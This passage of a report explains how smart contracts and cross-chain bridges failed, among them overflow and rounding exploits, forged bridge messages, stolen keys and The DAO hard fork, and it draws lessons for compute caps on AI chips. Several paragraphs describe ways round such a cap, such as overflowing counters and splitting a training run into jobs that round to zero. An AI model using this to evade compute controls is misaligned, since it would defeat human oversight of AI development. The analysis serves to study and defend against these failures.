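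The new rule even risked locking up money in other contracts. Some contracts were designed to be upgraded by destroying them and publishing new code at the same address, which the rule prevents. In the developers' forum thread *EIP-6780*, a participant warned that making such contracts final "can freeze assets". Another team in the same thread said that most of its contracts' functions would stop working and its users' funds would be locked indefinitely. The team had made those contracts impossible to upgrade so that users would not have to trust it. Before the change went ahead, the Ethereum Foundation commissioned a study of its effect on existing contracts, Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023).

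Developers are still removing what is left of the instruction. A contract can still permanently destroy ether if it self-destructs in the transaction that created it, and *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes to prevent this. Bylica replayed the chain's history and found only two such cases since the 2024 upgrade.

### Failure by lock-out

The DAO broke the invariant that a contract must hold at least as much as it owes. The frozen Parity wallets still held exactly what they should have, so a monitor that checked only for missing money would have found nothing wrong. The freeze instead broke the requirement that rightful owners can withdraw their money when they follow the procedure. Computer scientists call the first requirement a safety property (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

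A wallet that never pays anyone is safe from thieves, but its owners can't withdraw their money either. Programmers who worry only about theft will tend to add checks that refuse requests, and each check may also refuse an honest one. Removing checks risks allowing theft, as happened in July. A rule therefore needs tests to confirm that strangers can't withdraw and that owners still can after something the wallet depends on has failed.

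Lock-out may be a bigger danger for AI chips than for wallets. If thousands of chips ran the same policy code and it stopped approving jobs, they could all stop at once, though a fallback policy might keep some computing available. A government could also gain a great deal by shutting down a rival's data centres, whereas few people have a reason to freeze a stranger's ether, since a thief gains nothing from it.

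## Arithmetic: how overflow and rounding errors create money

The DAO ran its steps in the wrong order, and Parity left a privileged function open to strangers. A contract can also fail because of a single line of arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed amount of space, so a total can overflow, and Solidity has no fractions, so code has to round some results. If a total overflows or the code rounds the wrong way, the contract may credit someone with money that nobody paid in.

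### Numbers that wrap round

An 8-bit integer has eight binary digits, so it can hold any whole number from 0 to 255. The next number, 256, needs a ninth digit. The computer drops that digit and keeps the other eight, which are all zeros, so 255 + 1 gives 0. 128 + 128 also gives 0, and 250 + 250 gives 244, which is 500 minus 256. Subtraction wraps round in the other direction, so 0 − 1 gives 255. Programmers call this integer overflow.

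Ethereum's virtual machine uses 256-bit integers, which can hold numbers up to 2^256 − 1, or about 10^77. Contracts count ether and most tokens in units of 10^-18, so the limit is about 10^59 whole tokens, far more than any legitimate balance. But the caller of a function chooses its inputs, so an attacker can supply enormous numbers.

### BeautyChain

The BeautyChain project's token, BEC, had a function called batchTransfer for paying the same amount to several people at once. It multiplied the number of recipients by the amount, checked that the sender's balance covered the total, subtracted the total from that balance and credited each recipient. On 22 April 2018, an attacker who held no tokens called it with two recipients and 2^255 units for each.

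| Step | Honest payment of 10 to each of two people | Attack with 2^255 to each of two addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's balance before | 50 | 0 |
| Total, as the contract calculates it | 20 | 0 |
| Can the sender afford the total? | Yes | Yes |
| Sender's balance after | 30 | 0 |
| Credited to each recipient | 10 | 2^255 |

The true total was 2^256, which the contract stored as 0. Each address received more than 10^58 BEC, and the price dropped to zero almost instantly, according to *Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025). *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) puts the loss at $900 million. That figure probably reflects the market value of existing tokens, since the attacker could not have sold the new ones for anything near that amount.

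The obvious invariant for a token is that a transfer leaves the total supply unchanged. But a monitor that checked this by adding up all the balances in 256-bit arithmetic would have missed this attack, because the balances grew by exactly 2^256, which wraps around to zero.

BeautyChain's programmers knew about overflow. They used a library of safe arithmetic functions for most of the contract's calculations, as *solc-verify* (2019) points out, but wrote this one multiplication with the ordinary operator.

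Attackers exploited a similar fault in SmartMesh, another token, the same month. Its transferProxy function let a third party submit a transfer for someone else and collect a fee. The function checked that the owner's balance covered the amount plus the fee. An attacker chose an amount of about nine-sixteenths of 2^256 and a fee of about seven-sixteenths, so that they added up to exactly 2^256. The sum wrapped around to 0, and any balance passed the check. Verichains' *Integer overflow, simple but not easy* notes that the function did test for overflow later, when it updated the balances, so only the first addition was unchecked.

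Both faults spread because programmers copied one another's code. *Smart contracts, stupid humans* (Gerard, 2018) reports that the security firm PeckShield found more than a dozen tokens with the batchTransfer fault. The exchanges OKEx and Huobi Pro suspended trading in every token that followed ERC-20, Ethereum's common token standard, though other exchanges did not. The US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2018) lists the BeautyChain fault as CVE-2018-10299. Until 27 April 2018, the entry also included a warning that attackers could still exploit the fault through other exchanges and tokens. *Ethereum bug causes integer overflow in numerous ERC20 smart contracts* (The Next Web, 2018) reports that some developers said people were exaggerating the problem, because the faulty function was not part of the standard. They were right about the standard, but people who held tokens with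 the copied function were still at risk.

### Checked arithmetic

BeautyChain's programmers used SafeMath, a library published by OpenZeppelin. Its addition function adds two numbers and reverts the transaction if the result is smaller than the first number, which a correct sum never is. In the 8-bit example, 250 + 250 gives 244, which is less than 250, so the transaction reverts. For multiplication, SafeMath divides the result by one of the factors and checks that this gives the other. In the BeautyChain attack, the multiplication gave 0, and 0 divided by 2 is 0 rather than 2^255, so this check would have stopped the transfer.

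SafeMath works only where the programmer remembers to call it, and *Elysium* (2021) notes that it can miss overflows in smaller integers even then. Its checks apply to 256-bit numbers, but programmers often store smaller integers, such as 32-bit ones, to save on fees. The sum of two 32-bit integers always fits in 256 bits, so it passes the check. If the sum is too large for 32 bits, it then wraps round when the contract stores it as a 32-bit integer.

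Solidity's developers made the checks automatic on 16 December 2020. *Solidity 0.8.0 Release Announcement* (Solidity Team, 2020) explains that the compiler now adds a check to every ordinary addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that an overflow reverts the call. Each check matches the size of the number, so it also catches overflows in small integers. Programmers can still switch the checks off inside a block marked "unchecked", because they use gas and because some cryptographic code relies on numbers wrapping round. The compiler also doesn't check when a programmer explicitly converts a number to a smaller type, so converting 300 to an 8-bit integer gives 44.

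The new compiler did not protect contracts already on the chain, because its checks are extra instructions in the bytecode it produces. The virtual machine still lets numbers wrap round silently. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) shows the difference with a small contract that adds two 8-bit numbers. Adding 250 and 250 overflows when the contract is compiled with version 0.7.6, but stops with an error under 0.8.0. To protect an existing contract, its developers would have to recompile it, publish the result at a new address and persuade everyone to move their money, unless they had made the contract upgradeable.

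### Truebit: one unchecked addition

Truebit sells computing services on Ethereum and has its own token, TRU. One of its contracts sold new TRU for ether and bought TRU back. On 8 January 2026 an attacker used an overflow in the contract's price calculation to take 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million.

Truebit had set the prices to discourage anyone from buying and quickly reselling. If R is the contract's reserve of ether, S the number of tokens in existence and a the number a customer wants to buy, the code calculated the purchase price as

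R × (100a² + 200Sa) ÷ 25S²

while a seller received only a proportional share of the reserve. Someone who bought 1% as many tokens as already existed would pay about 8% of the reserve for them and could sell them back for about 1%.

The attacker asked for 240 million tokens when 162 million existed. The figures in BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) imply a correct price of about 177,000 ether, a number that fits easily into 256 bits. But the contract calculated the whole numerator before dividing, which meant multiplying three quantities, each counted in units of 10^-18. The attacker had picked an amount that pushed the result just past 2^256. It wrapped around to a number so small that the division gave less than one unit of ether, which the contract rounded down to zero. The attacker received the tokens for nothing, sold them back for 5,105 ether and repeated the cycle in the same transaction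 until the reserve was almost empty.

As in BeautyChain, the programmer used checked functions for most of the arithmetic but missed one operation, the addition of the two terms in the brackets.

Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that the fault had been in Truebit's contract since its launch almost five years earlier, when Solidity 0.8.0 was already available. Truebit had compiled it with version 0.6.10. A safer compiler therefore protects neither old contracts nor new ones whose programmers keep using an older version.

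Truebit had not published the contract's source code. BlockSec reconstructed the price formula from the bytecode, which anyone can download, and the attacker could have done the same. Keeping the source private probably deterred friendly reviewers more than thieves. According to CPO Magazine, someone had exploited the flaw months earlier in transactions worth a few thousand dollars each, so better monitoring might have caught the problem. Automated programs copied the attack as soon as it became public, and CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* records a second attacker who took another $224,000. Protos mentions speculation that thieves now use AI to search forgotten contracts for flaws.

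### Cetus: a faulty overflow check

Cetus is an exchange on Sui, a blockchain whose contracts are written in the language Move. Move stops a program when an ordinary addition or multiplication overflows. On 22 May 2025, an attacker still used an overflow to take about $223 million from Cetus, according to the exchange's own estimate (The Block, *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*).

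The overflow happened in a left shift, which moves a number's binary digits to the left and fills the gap with zeros. Shifting by 64 places multiplies the number by 2^64. Move does not check left shifts for overflow, so digits pushed past the left end are lost. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) says that leaving shifts unchecked is normal in languages with checked arithmetic, and that most auditors know this. The Solidity Team's list of operations that version 0.8.0 checks also omits shifts.

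Cetus therefore relied on the function checked_shlw, from a shared open-source library, to check for overflow. The function should have refused any number of 2^192 or more, because multiplying such a number by 2^64 gives at least 2^256, which is too large to fit. But its author set the threshold at 2^256 − 2^192, just below the largest number that fits, so the function accepted almost every number it should have refused.

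The same mistake is easier to see in 8 bits, where the largest number is 255. Suppose a function shifts a number two places left, which multiplies it by 4. It should refuse anything from 64 upwards, since 4 × 64 is 256. The equivalent faulty threshold is 192, so the function accepts 65, and 4 × 65 = 260 becomes 4.

Cetus used the shift to calculate the deposit required for a given share of a pool of tokens. The attacker requested a share of about 10^34 units, which made the number going into the shift slightly larger than 2^192. The result wrapped round to almost zero, so the contract required a deposit of only one unit of the token. The attacker then exchanged the enormous share for the pool's real tokens. About $162 million of the total remained frozen four days later, according to Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*.

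The auditing firm OtterSec had caught a closely related problem two years earlier. In early 2023 it reviewed a version of the code for another blockchain and found that the shift had no overflow check, which the developers then added on its recommendation. Dedaub traces the faulty threshold to a rewrite a couple of months later, when the team moved the code to Sui. Three firms, including OtterSec, reviewed the Sui version without finding the mistake, possibly because the library was outside the scope of their work.

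### Balancer: rounding in the customer's favour

Balancer lets people trade tokens against pools of money that other customers have deposited. On 3 November 2025 an attacker drained its pools by exploiting how the code rounded small numbers, without causing an overflow. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the loss at $128.64 million in less than 30 minutes. Other estimates run from $120 million to $125 million, and BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million was recovered.

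Some pools held tokens with slightly different values, so the code multiplied each amount by an exchange rate before comparing them. With a rate of 1.058, 17 units become 17.99, which the code rounded down to 17 because Solidity has no fractions. Rounding an amount this way always loses less than one unit, which is negligible on an ordinary trade of 17 million units but more than 5% of the value on a trade of 17.

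The code always rounded down, whichever side gained from it. When a customer asks to take 17 units out and the contract works out the price from a rounded-down figure, she pays too little. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, explain how the attacker turned this into a large profit. Balancer let customers make many trades in one batch and settle only the final difference. The attack used that feature in three stages:

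1. The attacker spent shares of a pool that they did not yet own, exchanging them for nearly all of the pool's tokens. This left balances so small that losing one unit mattered.
2. They ran a cycle of three trades over and over. The first trade set up a balance of about 18 units, the second took out 17 of them too cheaply, and the third restored the balances for the next round. Each cycle lowered the value that the pool's formula gave to its shares.
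3. They bought back the shares they owed at the reduced price and kept the difference.

Checked arithmetic could not have stopped this, because 17 is a valid number. For every calculation, the programmer has to decide which way to round and consider what happens when somebody repeats it hundreds of times. The usual rule is to round in the contract's favour. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that this rule is not enough when a customer can chain several operations.

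Balancer's programmers had noticed the rounding and wrote in a code comment that they expected its impact "to be minimal". In an earlier version, they also wrote that there would be no error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. In 2021 the developers replaced it to include exchange rates, so the comment's assumption no longer held.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, also reported the rounding problem to Balancer in October 2021, but could not tell whether it was exploitable in the pools under review and marked its severity as undetermined. The firm's 2022 review covered the type of pool that the attacker later drained, but not the arithmetic library. Trail of Bits says that few people in the industry then regarded rounding as a serious risk. That changed after thieves used a rounding fault to empty the lending service Hundred Finance in 2023 and used the same fault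 against Sonne Finance a year later.

### The Bitcoin overflow of 2010

Overflow can create money even where users cannot write contracts like Ethereum's. On 15 August 2010, one transaction created about 184 billion bitcoins, though the network's rules allow no more than 21 million. The error was in the built-in code that every node used to check payments.

A Bitcoin payment takes in some coins and sends them to one or more recipients. Nodes had to check that the payment sent out no more than it took in. They added up the outgoing amounts as 64-bit signed integers, which can hold at most about 92.2 billion bitcoins. A larger total wraps round to a negative number. Someone made a payment that took in 0.5 bitcoin and sent 92.2 billion to each of two addresses. As Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) explains, the total came out at about −0.01, which is less than 0.5, so the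 payment passed. The nodes checked that each amount was not negative, but they didn't check the sum. The amounts were so close to the maximum that the sender must have chosen them deliberately, though nobody knows why.

Bitcoin's developers published a correction within five hours. It rejected any payment in which a single amount or the total exceeded 21 million bitcoins. Nodes running the old software kept extending the chain that contained the false coins until the corrected chain overtook it at block 74,691. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* records that all nodes then accepted the corrected chain.

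The faulty check added some numbers and compared the total with a limit, and a compute cap would be about as simple. A cap of 10^26 operations needs a counter of at least 87 bits. A 64-bit counter wraps around to zero at about 1.8 × 10^19, which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second would reach in about five hours. Counting in larger units would avoid the overflow but make rounding matter. If the device counted in units of 10^15 operations and rounded each job down, a developer could split a training run into jobs just short of one unit, and each would count as zero.

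## Claims from outside: how bridges accepted false evidence

The contracts described so far needed only facts recorded on their own chain. Truebit's contract miscalculated a price, but it used the correct reserve and token supply. A bridge locks assets on one blockchain and issues or releases matching assets on another, so its contracts have to act on events recorded on a different chain. Thieves have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars at a time by getting these contracts to accept false evidence of those events.

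### How a bridge works

Suppose Anna has 10 ether on Ethereum (chain A) and wants to spend it on chain B, where fees are lower. The bridge has a contract on each chain.

1. Anna sends her 10 ether to the contract on A, which locks it and logs the deposit.
2. A relayer, usually a server that watches A, sends the contract on B a message about the deposit.
3. The contract on B checks the message.
4. If the message passes, the contract issues 10 tokens to Anna on B.

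The tokens have value because their holders can exchange them for the locked ether. To make the exchange, Anna has the contract on B destroy her tokens, and the contract on A releases 10 ether when it receives a message from B.

The bridge's invariant is that the contract on A holds at least as much ether as there are tokens on B. A false message can break it by causing the contract on B to issue tokens with no ether behind them, or the contract on A to release ether that belongs to other people.

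The contract on B can't look up Anna's deposit. All of B's nodes must get the same result when they run a transaction, so a contract can use only B's records and the data supplied with the transaction. If it could query Ethereum directly, two nodes that ran the query at different moments might get different answers and end up with different ledgers. Someone therefore has to bring evidence of the deposit to B.

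*SoK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways of checking such evidence. Most of the 30 largest bridges it examined used named signers, often called validators, and accepted a message once enough of them had signed it. An "optimistic" bridge accepts a message unless a watcher proves fraud within a set time. In an atomic swap, two people trade directly across the chains, and either both halves of the trade happen or neither does. The fourth method is a light client, a program on B that follows A's blocks without storing all of A's data.

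A light client usually relies on Merkle proofs, which are built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing the data changes the hash. Suppose a block on A contains transactions 1, 2, 3 and 4. A computer hashes each transaction, hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), then hashes those two results together to get a single "root". To prove that transaction 1 is in the block, Anna supplies the transaction, the hash of transaction 2 and the combined hash of 3 and 4. The contract on B recalculates the root from these and checks that it matches the one it has stored. The proof is worthless if the stored root is false, so the contract needs a trustworthy source for roots.

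Belenkov, Callens and colleagues (2023), in another review titled *SoK*, give two reasons why thieves favour bridges. Many bridges keep all their locked assets in one or two contracts, so a single attack can take a large sum. Bridges also have more parts to attack than an ordinary contract, with code on two chains and servers in between.

### Faulty checks: Wormhole, Nomad and Binance

Wormhole let people use ether on Solana, another blockchain. It had 19 validators, called guardians, and a message needed signatures from 13 of them. In February 2022 an attacker created 120,000 wrapped ether on Solana without depositing anything. AMBCrypto values the theft at $326 million.

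Wormhole's program on Solana relied on a built-in Solana program to check the guardians' signatures, then read a system record to confirm that the built-in program had run. But it read the record with an outdated function that did not confirm that the record was the real one. The attacker supplied a fake record showing that the signatures had been checked, and Wormhole's program accepted it, even though the guardians had signed nothing and their keys were safe.

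Nomad lost about $190 million in August 2022 because of a mistake in an update. Its contract handled each message in two steps. First, someone proved that the message belonged under a certain root, and the contract stored that root with the message. Later, the contract looked up the stored root and paid out if it was on a trusted list. On Ethereum, a record that nobody has written to reads as zero, so looking up the root of an unproved message returned zero. The update added zero to the trusted list, so the contract accepted every unproved message.

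Once the first theft from Nomad was visible on the chain, others could repeat it without any skill. They copied the thief's transaction, replaced the thief's address with their own and sent it again, and hundreds of addresses received money. Nomad was an optimistic bridge, which accepts messages after a waiting period in which watchers can object. The watchers had no time to object because the contract treated the zero root as one whose waiting period had already ended.

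In October 2022, an attacker exploited a bug in the code that Binance's bridge used to check Merkle proofs. According to Belenkov and colleagues, the attacker paid a fee of 100 BNB, Binance's currency, to register as a relayer, then submitted a forged proof based on an empty block from 2020. The code skipped one field of the proof when it recalculated the root. The attacker put a false deposit in that field, and the root still matched. Belenkov and colleagues put the loss at almost $600 million, though much of that never left Binance's chain because validators halted the chain.

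A light client removes the need to trust a group of signers, but it adds complicated code that has to be correct. Belenkov and colleagues say light-client contracts are very difficult to build, which makes them expensive and prone to security flaws. Some developers hope to do most of the checking outside the chain and have the contract verify only a short mathematical proof that the checking was correct.

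### Stolen keys: Ronin

Ronin was the blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge to Ethereum required signatures from five of nine validators. In March 2022 thieves obtained five keys and used them to sign two withdrawals, one of 173,600 ether and one of 25.5 million tokens backed by dollars. Belenkov and colleagues describe the theft as the largest bridge hack, at almost $600 million.

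The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold of five. A fifth belonged to a separate organisation, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. Nobody revoked the permission afterwards, so a thief who broke into Sky Mavis could sign for all five.

Ronin's contract checked the signatures correctly and paid out as its rules required. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and the bridge didn't have it.

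### False data: KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited to earn rewards. When holders move rsETH from Ethereum to another chain, a contract on Ethereum locks the original tokens. On 18 April 2026 that contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, because of a message about a transfer that never took place.

The bridge ran on LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains. LayerZero (2026) published a detailed report on the theft, with contributions from the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant. According to the report, each application chooses its own "verifiers", services that watch the source chain and sign the messages they find there. LayerZero's contracts deliver a message only when all the required verifiers have signed the same contents. KelpDAO required only one verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

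This verifier learned what was happening on the source chain by querying nodes, some run by LayerZero Labs and some by outside providers. The attackers corrupted its view of the chain in five stages:

1. On 6 March they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading a malicious code repository, which installed malware on the developer's laptop. The malware collected session keys, the codes that keep a user logged in.
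2. From 30 March they used the session keys to explore the company's cloud systems.
3. Between 16 and 18 April they altered the software running on two of the company's own nodes. The nodes now sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
4. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April they flooded the outside nodes with traffic until those nodes stopped answering. The verifier automatically switched to the two nodes that the attackers had altered.
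5. At 17:35 the verifier signed the false message, and the contract on Ethereum released the rsETH.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

The investigators found no sign that the attackers had stolen the verifier's signing keys. The signatures were genuine, and the contracts checked them correctly. Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, found no bug in the contract that released the tokens. The verifier was supposed to sign only after a transfer was final on the source chain, but the altered nodes reported the invented transfer as final.

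LayerZero Labs had built in some redundancy. Its first account, the *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), describes the two altered nodes as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. But one developer's credentials gave access to both.

Switching to the remaining nodes was also a choice to keep the service running. If the verifier had stopped signing when it lost contact with the outside nodes, the theft would have failed, but every honest customer would have had to wait. LayerZero Labs has since made the verifier require agreement between several sources across different providers, hosting environments and regions. An attacker who knocks enough of them offline could still halt transfers, much as the Parity wallets stopped paying out, but would find it harder to steal.

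### The dispute over the single verifier

A second required verifier with its own nodes would probably have stopped the theft, because it would have found no matching transfer and would not have signed. In its first statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for ignoring advice to use several verifiers. According to Index.vn, KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation. OpenZeppelin says that the single verifier was the default, but that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two.

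LayerZero later reported that KelpDAO's bridge had once required two verifiers and that its owner had reduced this to one. The account that could change this setting was an ordinary one with a single key. LayerZero now recommends requiring several people's signatures for such changes.

By then the company had also accepted part of the blame. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* quotes its apology for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transfers: "We didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing." LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign for any application that relies on its verifier alone, and plans to raise the default to three required verifiers. Its contracts haven't changed, so an application could still rely on a single verifier run by someone else.

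KelpDAO's reliance on a single verifier was common. The data firm Dune examined 2,665 application contracts on LayerZero and found that 47% used a single verifier, according to The Defiant's *Dune Analytics Reveals 47% of LayerZero OApps Use Minimal DVN Security*. That share is not weighted by value, and many of the contracts may have held very little money. LayerZero says the theft affected only one application, about 0.14% of the total. But any other application that relied solely on the same verifier was exposed to the same attack, so the attackers' choice of target probably limited the damage more than the design did.

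### Genuine proofs of unfunded withdrawals: Verus

Verus is a small blockchain with a bridge to Ethereum. On 18 May 2026 an attacker put in about one cent's worth of Verus's currency and took out ether and other tokens worth about $11.6 million. The security firm Blockaid found that the bridge performed three checks correctly but lacked a fourth, according to CryptoPotato's *Hacker Steals Over $11M From Verus-Ethereum Bridge*.

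| Check on Ethereum | What it was meant to establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least 8 of the 15 notaries signed the root? | The root came from Verus | Passed |
| Did the Merkle proof lead to that root? | The withdrawal request was recorded on Verus | Passed |
| Did the list of payouts match the hash in the request? | Nobody had altered the list since | Passed |
| Did the payouts match the amount paid in on Verus? | The withdrawal had money behind it | Not checked |

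The attacker wrote a request on Verus that contained the hash of a list of huge payouts but did not state any amounts paid in. The request broke none of Verus's rules, so Verus accepted it and the notaries signed the root that covered it. The attacker then submitted the list to the contract on Ethereum, which checked that the list matched the hash and then made the payouts. Halborn, another security firm, points out that both sides of the bridge checked the request but neither was responsible for comparing the amounts paid in with the amounts paid out. Blockaid estimated that the missing check would take about ten lines of code.

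BlockSec's *~$104.6M Lost* (2026) gives a different diagnosis, based on Verus's repair. The attacker's request was a "supplemental" record, a type meant to carry extra data for an ordinary withdrawal request, not to trigger a payment by itself. The repaired contract rejects such records. Both diagnoses can be correct, since either check would have blocked this attack. But rejecting supplemental records doesn't establish that an ordinary request is backed by funds.

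The attacker returned about three-quarters of the money under a deal with Verus and kept the rest as a reward. According to Rekt's anonymous article *VerusCoin*, Verus moved about 1,192 of the recovered ether back into the bridge on 8 July. Fifteen days later, a different attacker took about $7.5 million more.

Blockaid said that the July theft used the same contract, entry path and class of vulnerability as the one in May, according to The Block's *New Verus-Ethereum bridge attack drains $7.5 million through flaw used in May* (2026). But the fault in the code was different. Rekt says that the repaired check worked and that the attacker found another way to withdraw money that nobody had paid in.

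CertiK's *Verus Incident Analysis* traces the July theft to a difference in how the two chains read the same data. The notaries regularly sign checkpoints that list the latest root for each chain. The attacker submitted checkpoints that listed Verus more than once, with the genuine root first and a false one after it. Verus's software kept only the first entry, so the notaries' computers found nothing wrong and eleven notaries signed. The Ethereum contract read the same list but overwrote the stored root at each Verus entry, so it ended up with the false one. The attacker could then "prove" a withdrawal request that Verus had never recorded.

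Rekt's article says instead that the root was genuine and only the request was forged. CertiK's account is more convincing because it follows the duplicate entries through both programs. If the root was false, comparing the payout with the amount paid in would not be enough to fix the bridge, because the attacker could have invented a request showing any amount. Verus would also need to make both programs read checkpoints the same way, or reject any checkpoint with duplicate entries.

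### Counts by cause

Zhang and colleagues collected all 31 bridge attacks reported between July 2021 and July 2023 and found ten types of vulnerability. They grouped these into faults in permissions, program logic, events and websites. Events are the log entries that relayers read, so a contract that logs a deposit nobody made can mislead an honest relayer. The sample contains only attacks that became public, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a given bridge is to fail.

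Belenkov and colleagues chose a narrower sample, the attacks that came after an earlier review of eight cases, and sorted these attacks by the part of the bridge that failed. Of four attacks on the contracts that hold locked assets, one used stolen keys and three exploited missing or faulty checks. They also say that several bridge hacks resulted from poor IT practices rather than faulty contracts. Most of the authors work for Quantstamp, a company that audits contracts.

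Contract faults also account for most of the large thefts of 2022. Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue as Verus exploit brings 2026 total* (2026) lists six that year, worth $1.9 billion together, and attributes all except Ronin and Harmony to faulty contracts. Subtracting Ronin's loss and Harmony's, which was about $100 million, leaves roughly $1.2 billion caused by contract faults.

The losses in 2026 look very different. Protos cites a count by the security firm PeckShield of eight bridge hacks and almost $329 million in losses from January to mid-May. The KelpDAO theft alone makes up nearly 90% of that total, so false data caused far more damage than faulty contracts. One theft doesn't establish a trend, but Protos also says that attackers seeking the largest sums have mostly moved from exploiting contract bugs to deceiving staff and compromising suppliers. The count ends before the second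 Verus theft and excludes the $285 million that thieves took from the exchange Drift in April by abusing its administrative powers.

### What correct code can't establish

Better contract code would have prevented the Wormhole and Nomad thefts and the first Verus theft. At Ronin and KelpDAO, the contracts correctly applied their rules to false claims. Their programmers could have required more evidence, but no check on Ethereum could show whether a signer had accurate information about the other chain.

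Code can still limit the damage from a false claim. For example, a contract might release no more than 5,000 rsETH an hour, even if a larger request has valid signatures. KelpDAO's attackers would then have needed almost a day to take 116,500 rsETH, and someone might have noticed in time. But the limit would also delay an honest customer withdrawing a large balance.

A compute cap would also depend on outside claims, because each device's total includes figures from other devices' logs. If one device performs 20,000 operations but reports 2,000, the other devices' totals will be too low even though their arithmetic is correct.

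Petrie and Aarne's idea of using a public blockchain to prove the age of data has the same weakness as a bridge, because somebody has to tell the chip what the blockchain contains. KelpDAO's attackers spent six weeks gaining the access they needed to feed the verifier false data and cut off its honest sources. A chip's owner already controls its network connection and could simply block honest sources. The chip would therefore have to check the blockchain's own signatures and refuse to proceed without recent ones.

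## Repairing and changing rules after deployment

After The DAO theft, investors had about a month to act, while the ether frozen in Parity's wallets could not be moved at all. In both cases the code gave nobody a way to fix the problem in time, so the only full remedy was to change Ethereum itself. Ethereum's participants did that for The DAO's investors but not for the owners of the Parity wallets. Many developers have since built repair powers into their contracts, and thieves have learned to use them too.

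### The race for The DAO's ether

After the theft of 17 June 2016, the stolen ether had to stay until mid-July in a child fund nicknamed the "Dark DAO". Friendly hackers used the same exploit to move the other 70% of the money into a "Whitehat DAO". According to Hacking Distributed, returning that ether would have given investors 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in.

The rescue didn't end the fight over the money, because every child fund ran the same faulty code. The thief had already followed some investors who were splitting off, and so could attack their new funds too.

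On the day of the theft, Buterin proposed a soft fork. A soft fork tightens a blockchain's rules, so it works once most miners adopt it. (Miners ran the computers that assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time.) Under the proposal, miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. No past transaction would change, and the stolen ether would stay where it was while people debated what to do next.

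Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained how miners could vote on the freeze. Each block had a limit on the total gas its transactions could use, then about 4.7 million, and miners could raise or lower it slightly. Those in favour would run a version of Geth, a widely used program for Ethereum nodes, that lowered the limit. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, the freeze would begin. The freeze would also trap the money of people who had split honestly, and Szilágyi proposed a later patch to exempt them.

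Two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed described a flaw in the plan. A normal transaction pays for its gas even when it fails. Under the soft fork, miners had to leave any transaction that called the Dark DAO out of the block, so they could not collect its fee. An attacker could send a transaction that made a million calculations and called the Dark DAO only in its last step, and the miner would run all of them without being paid. The attacker could also offer a very high fee to get the transaction processed first, since nobody would collect it. Blocks might end up almost empty, and somebody who had bet on a fall in the price of ether would profit.

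Miners could not avoid this by reading each program before running it, because an attacker could have the program compute the Dark DAO's address as it ran instead of writing the address in the code. No general method can predict what every possible program will do. So the expressiveness that let programmers write The DAO also made it hard to block transactions that touched it. A week later, *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (Hacking Distributed, 2016), by the same researchers, argued that the weakness affects any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what the transactions do when run. The researchers saw this as partly good, since it lets users punish miners who censor.

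In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated the flaw's likelihood and severity as high and advised people to vote against the soft fork until someone found a better solution. Miners quickly raised the gas ceiling above 4 million, according to DAO Wiki, and the freeze never took effect.

### The hard fork

The only remaining option was a hard fork. A fork that listed the accounts to be emptied had to happen before 21 July, because from that date the thief could split again and move the ether to new addresses. Motherboard quotes Slock.it's Stephan Tual calling the fund "a moving target" after that date.

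Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the plan on 15 July:

1. At block 1,880,000, the developers would fix a list of accounts: The DAO, all its child funds and the side accounts attached to them.
2. At block 1,920,000, every node running the new software would move all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract. No key holder would sign anything.
3. Investors would hand their tokens to the recovery contract and receive 1 ether for every 100.

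The list included honest child funds as well as the thief's, and The DAO's curators were to resolve the difficult cases by hand. Wilcke wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that the Ethereum Foundation could not make the decision alone. A poll would decide whether Geth adopted the fork by default. Each ether counted as one vote, so large holders had far more say than others.

The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether had moved to the recovery contract and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain. By the time he posted, investors had received about 4.5 million ether.

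The nodes changed some balances from one block to the next, but the theft and every other past transaction stayed in the ledger. Fortune (2016) was therefore wrong to call this a "full rollback". It was also wrong to say that this removed about 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts, because that figure included everything the friendly hackers had rescued, which was more than twice what the thief held.

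Some participants rejected the change and kept running the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the stolen ether. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, told users that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount of both currencies.

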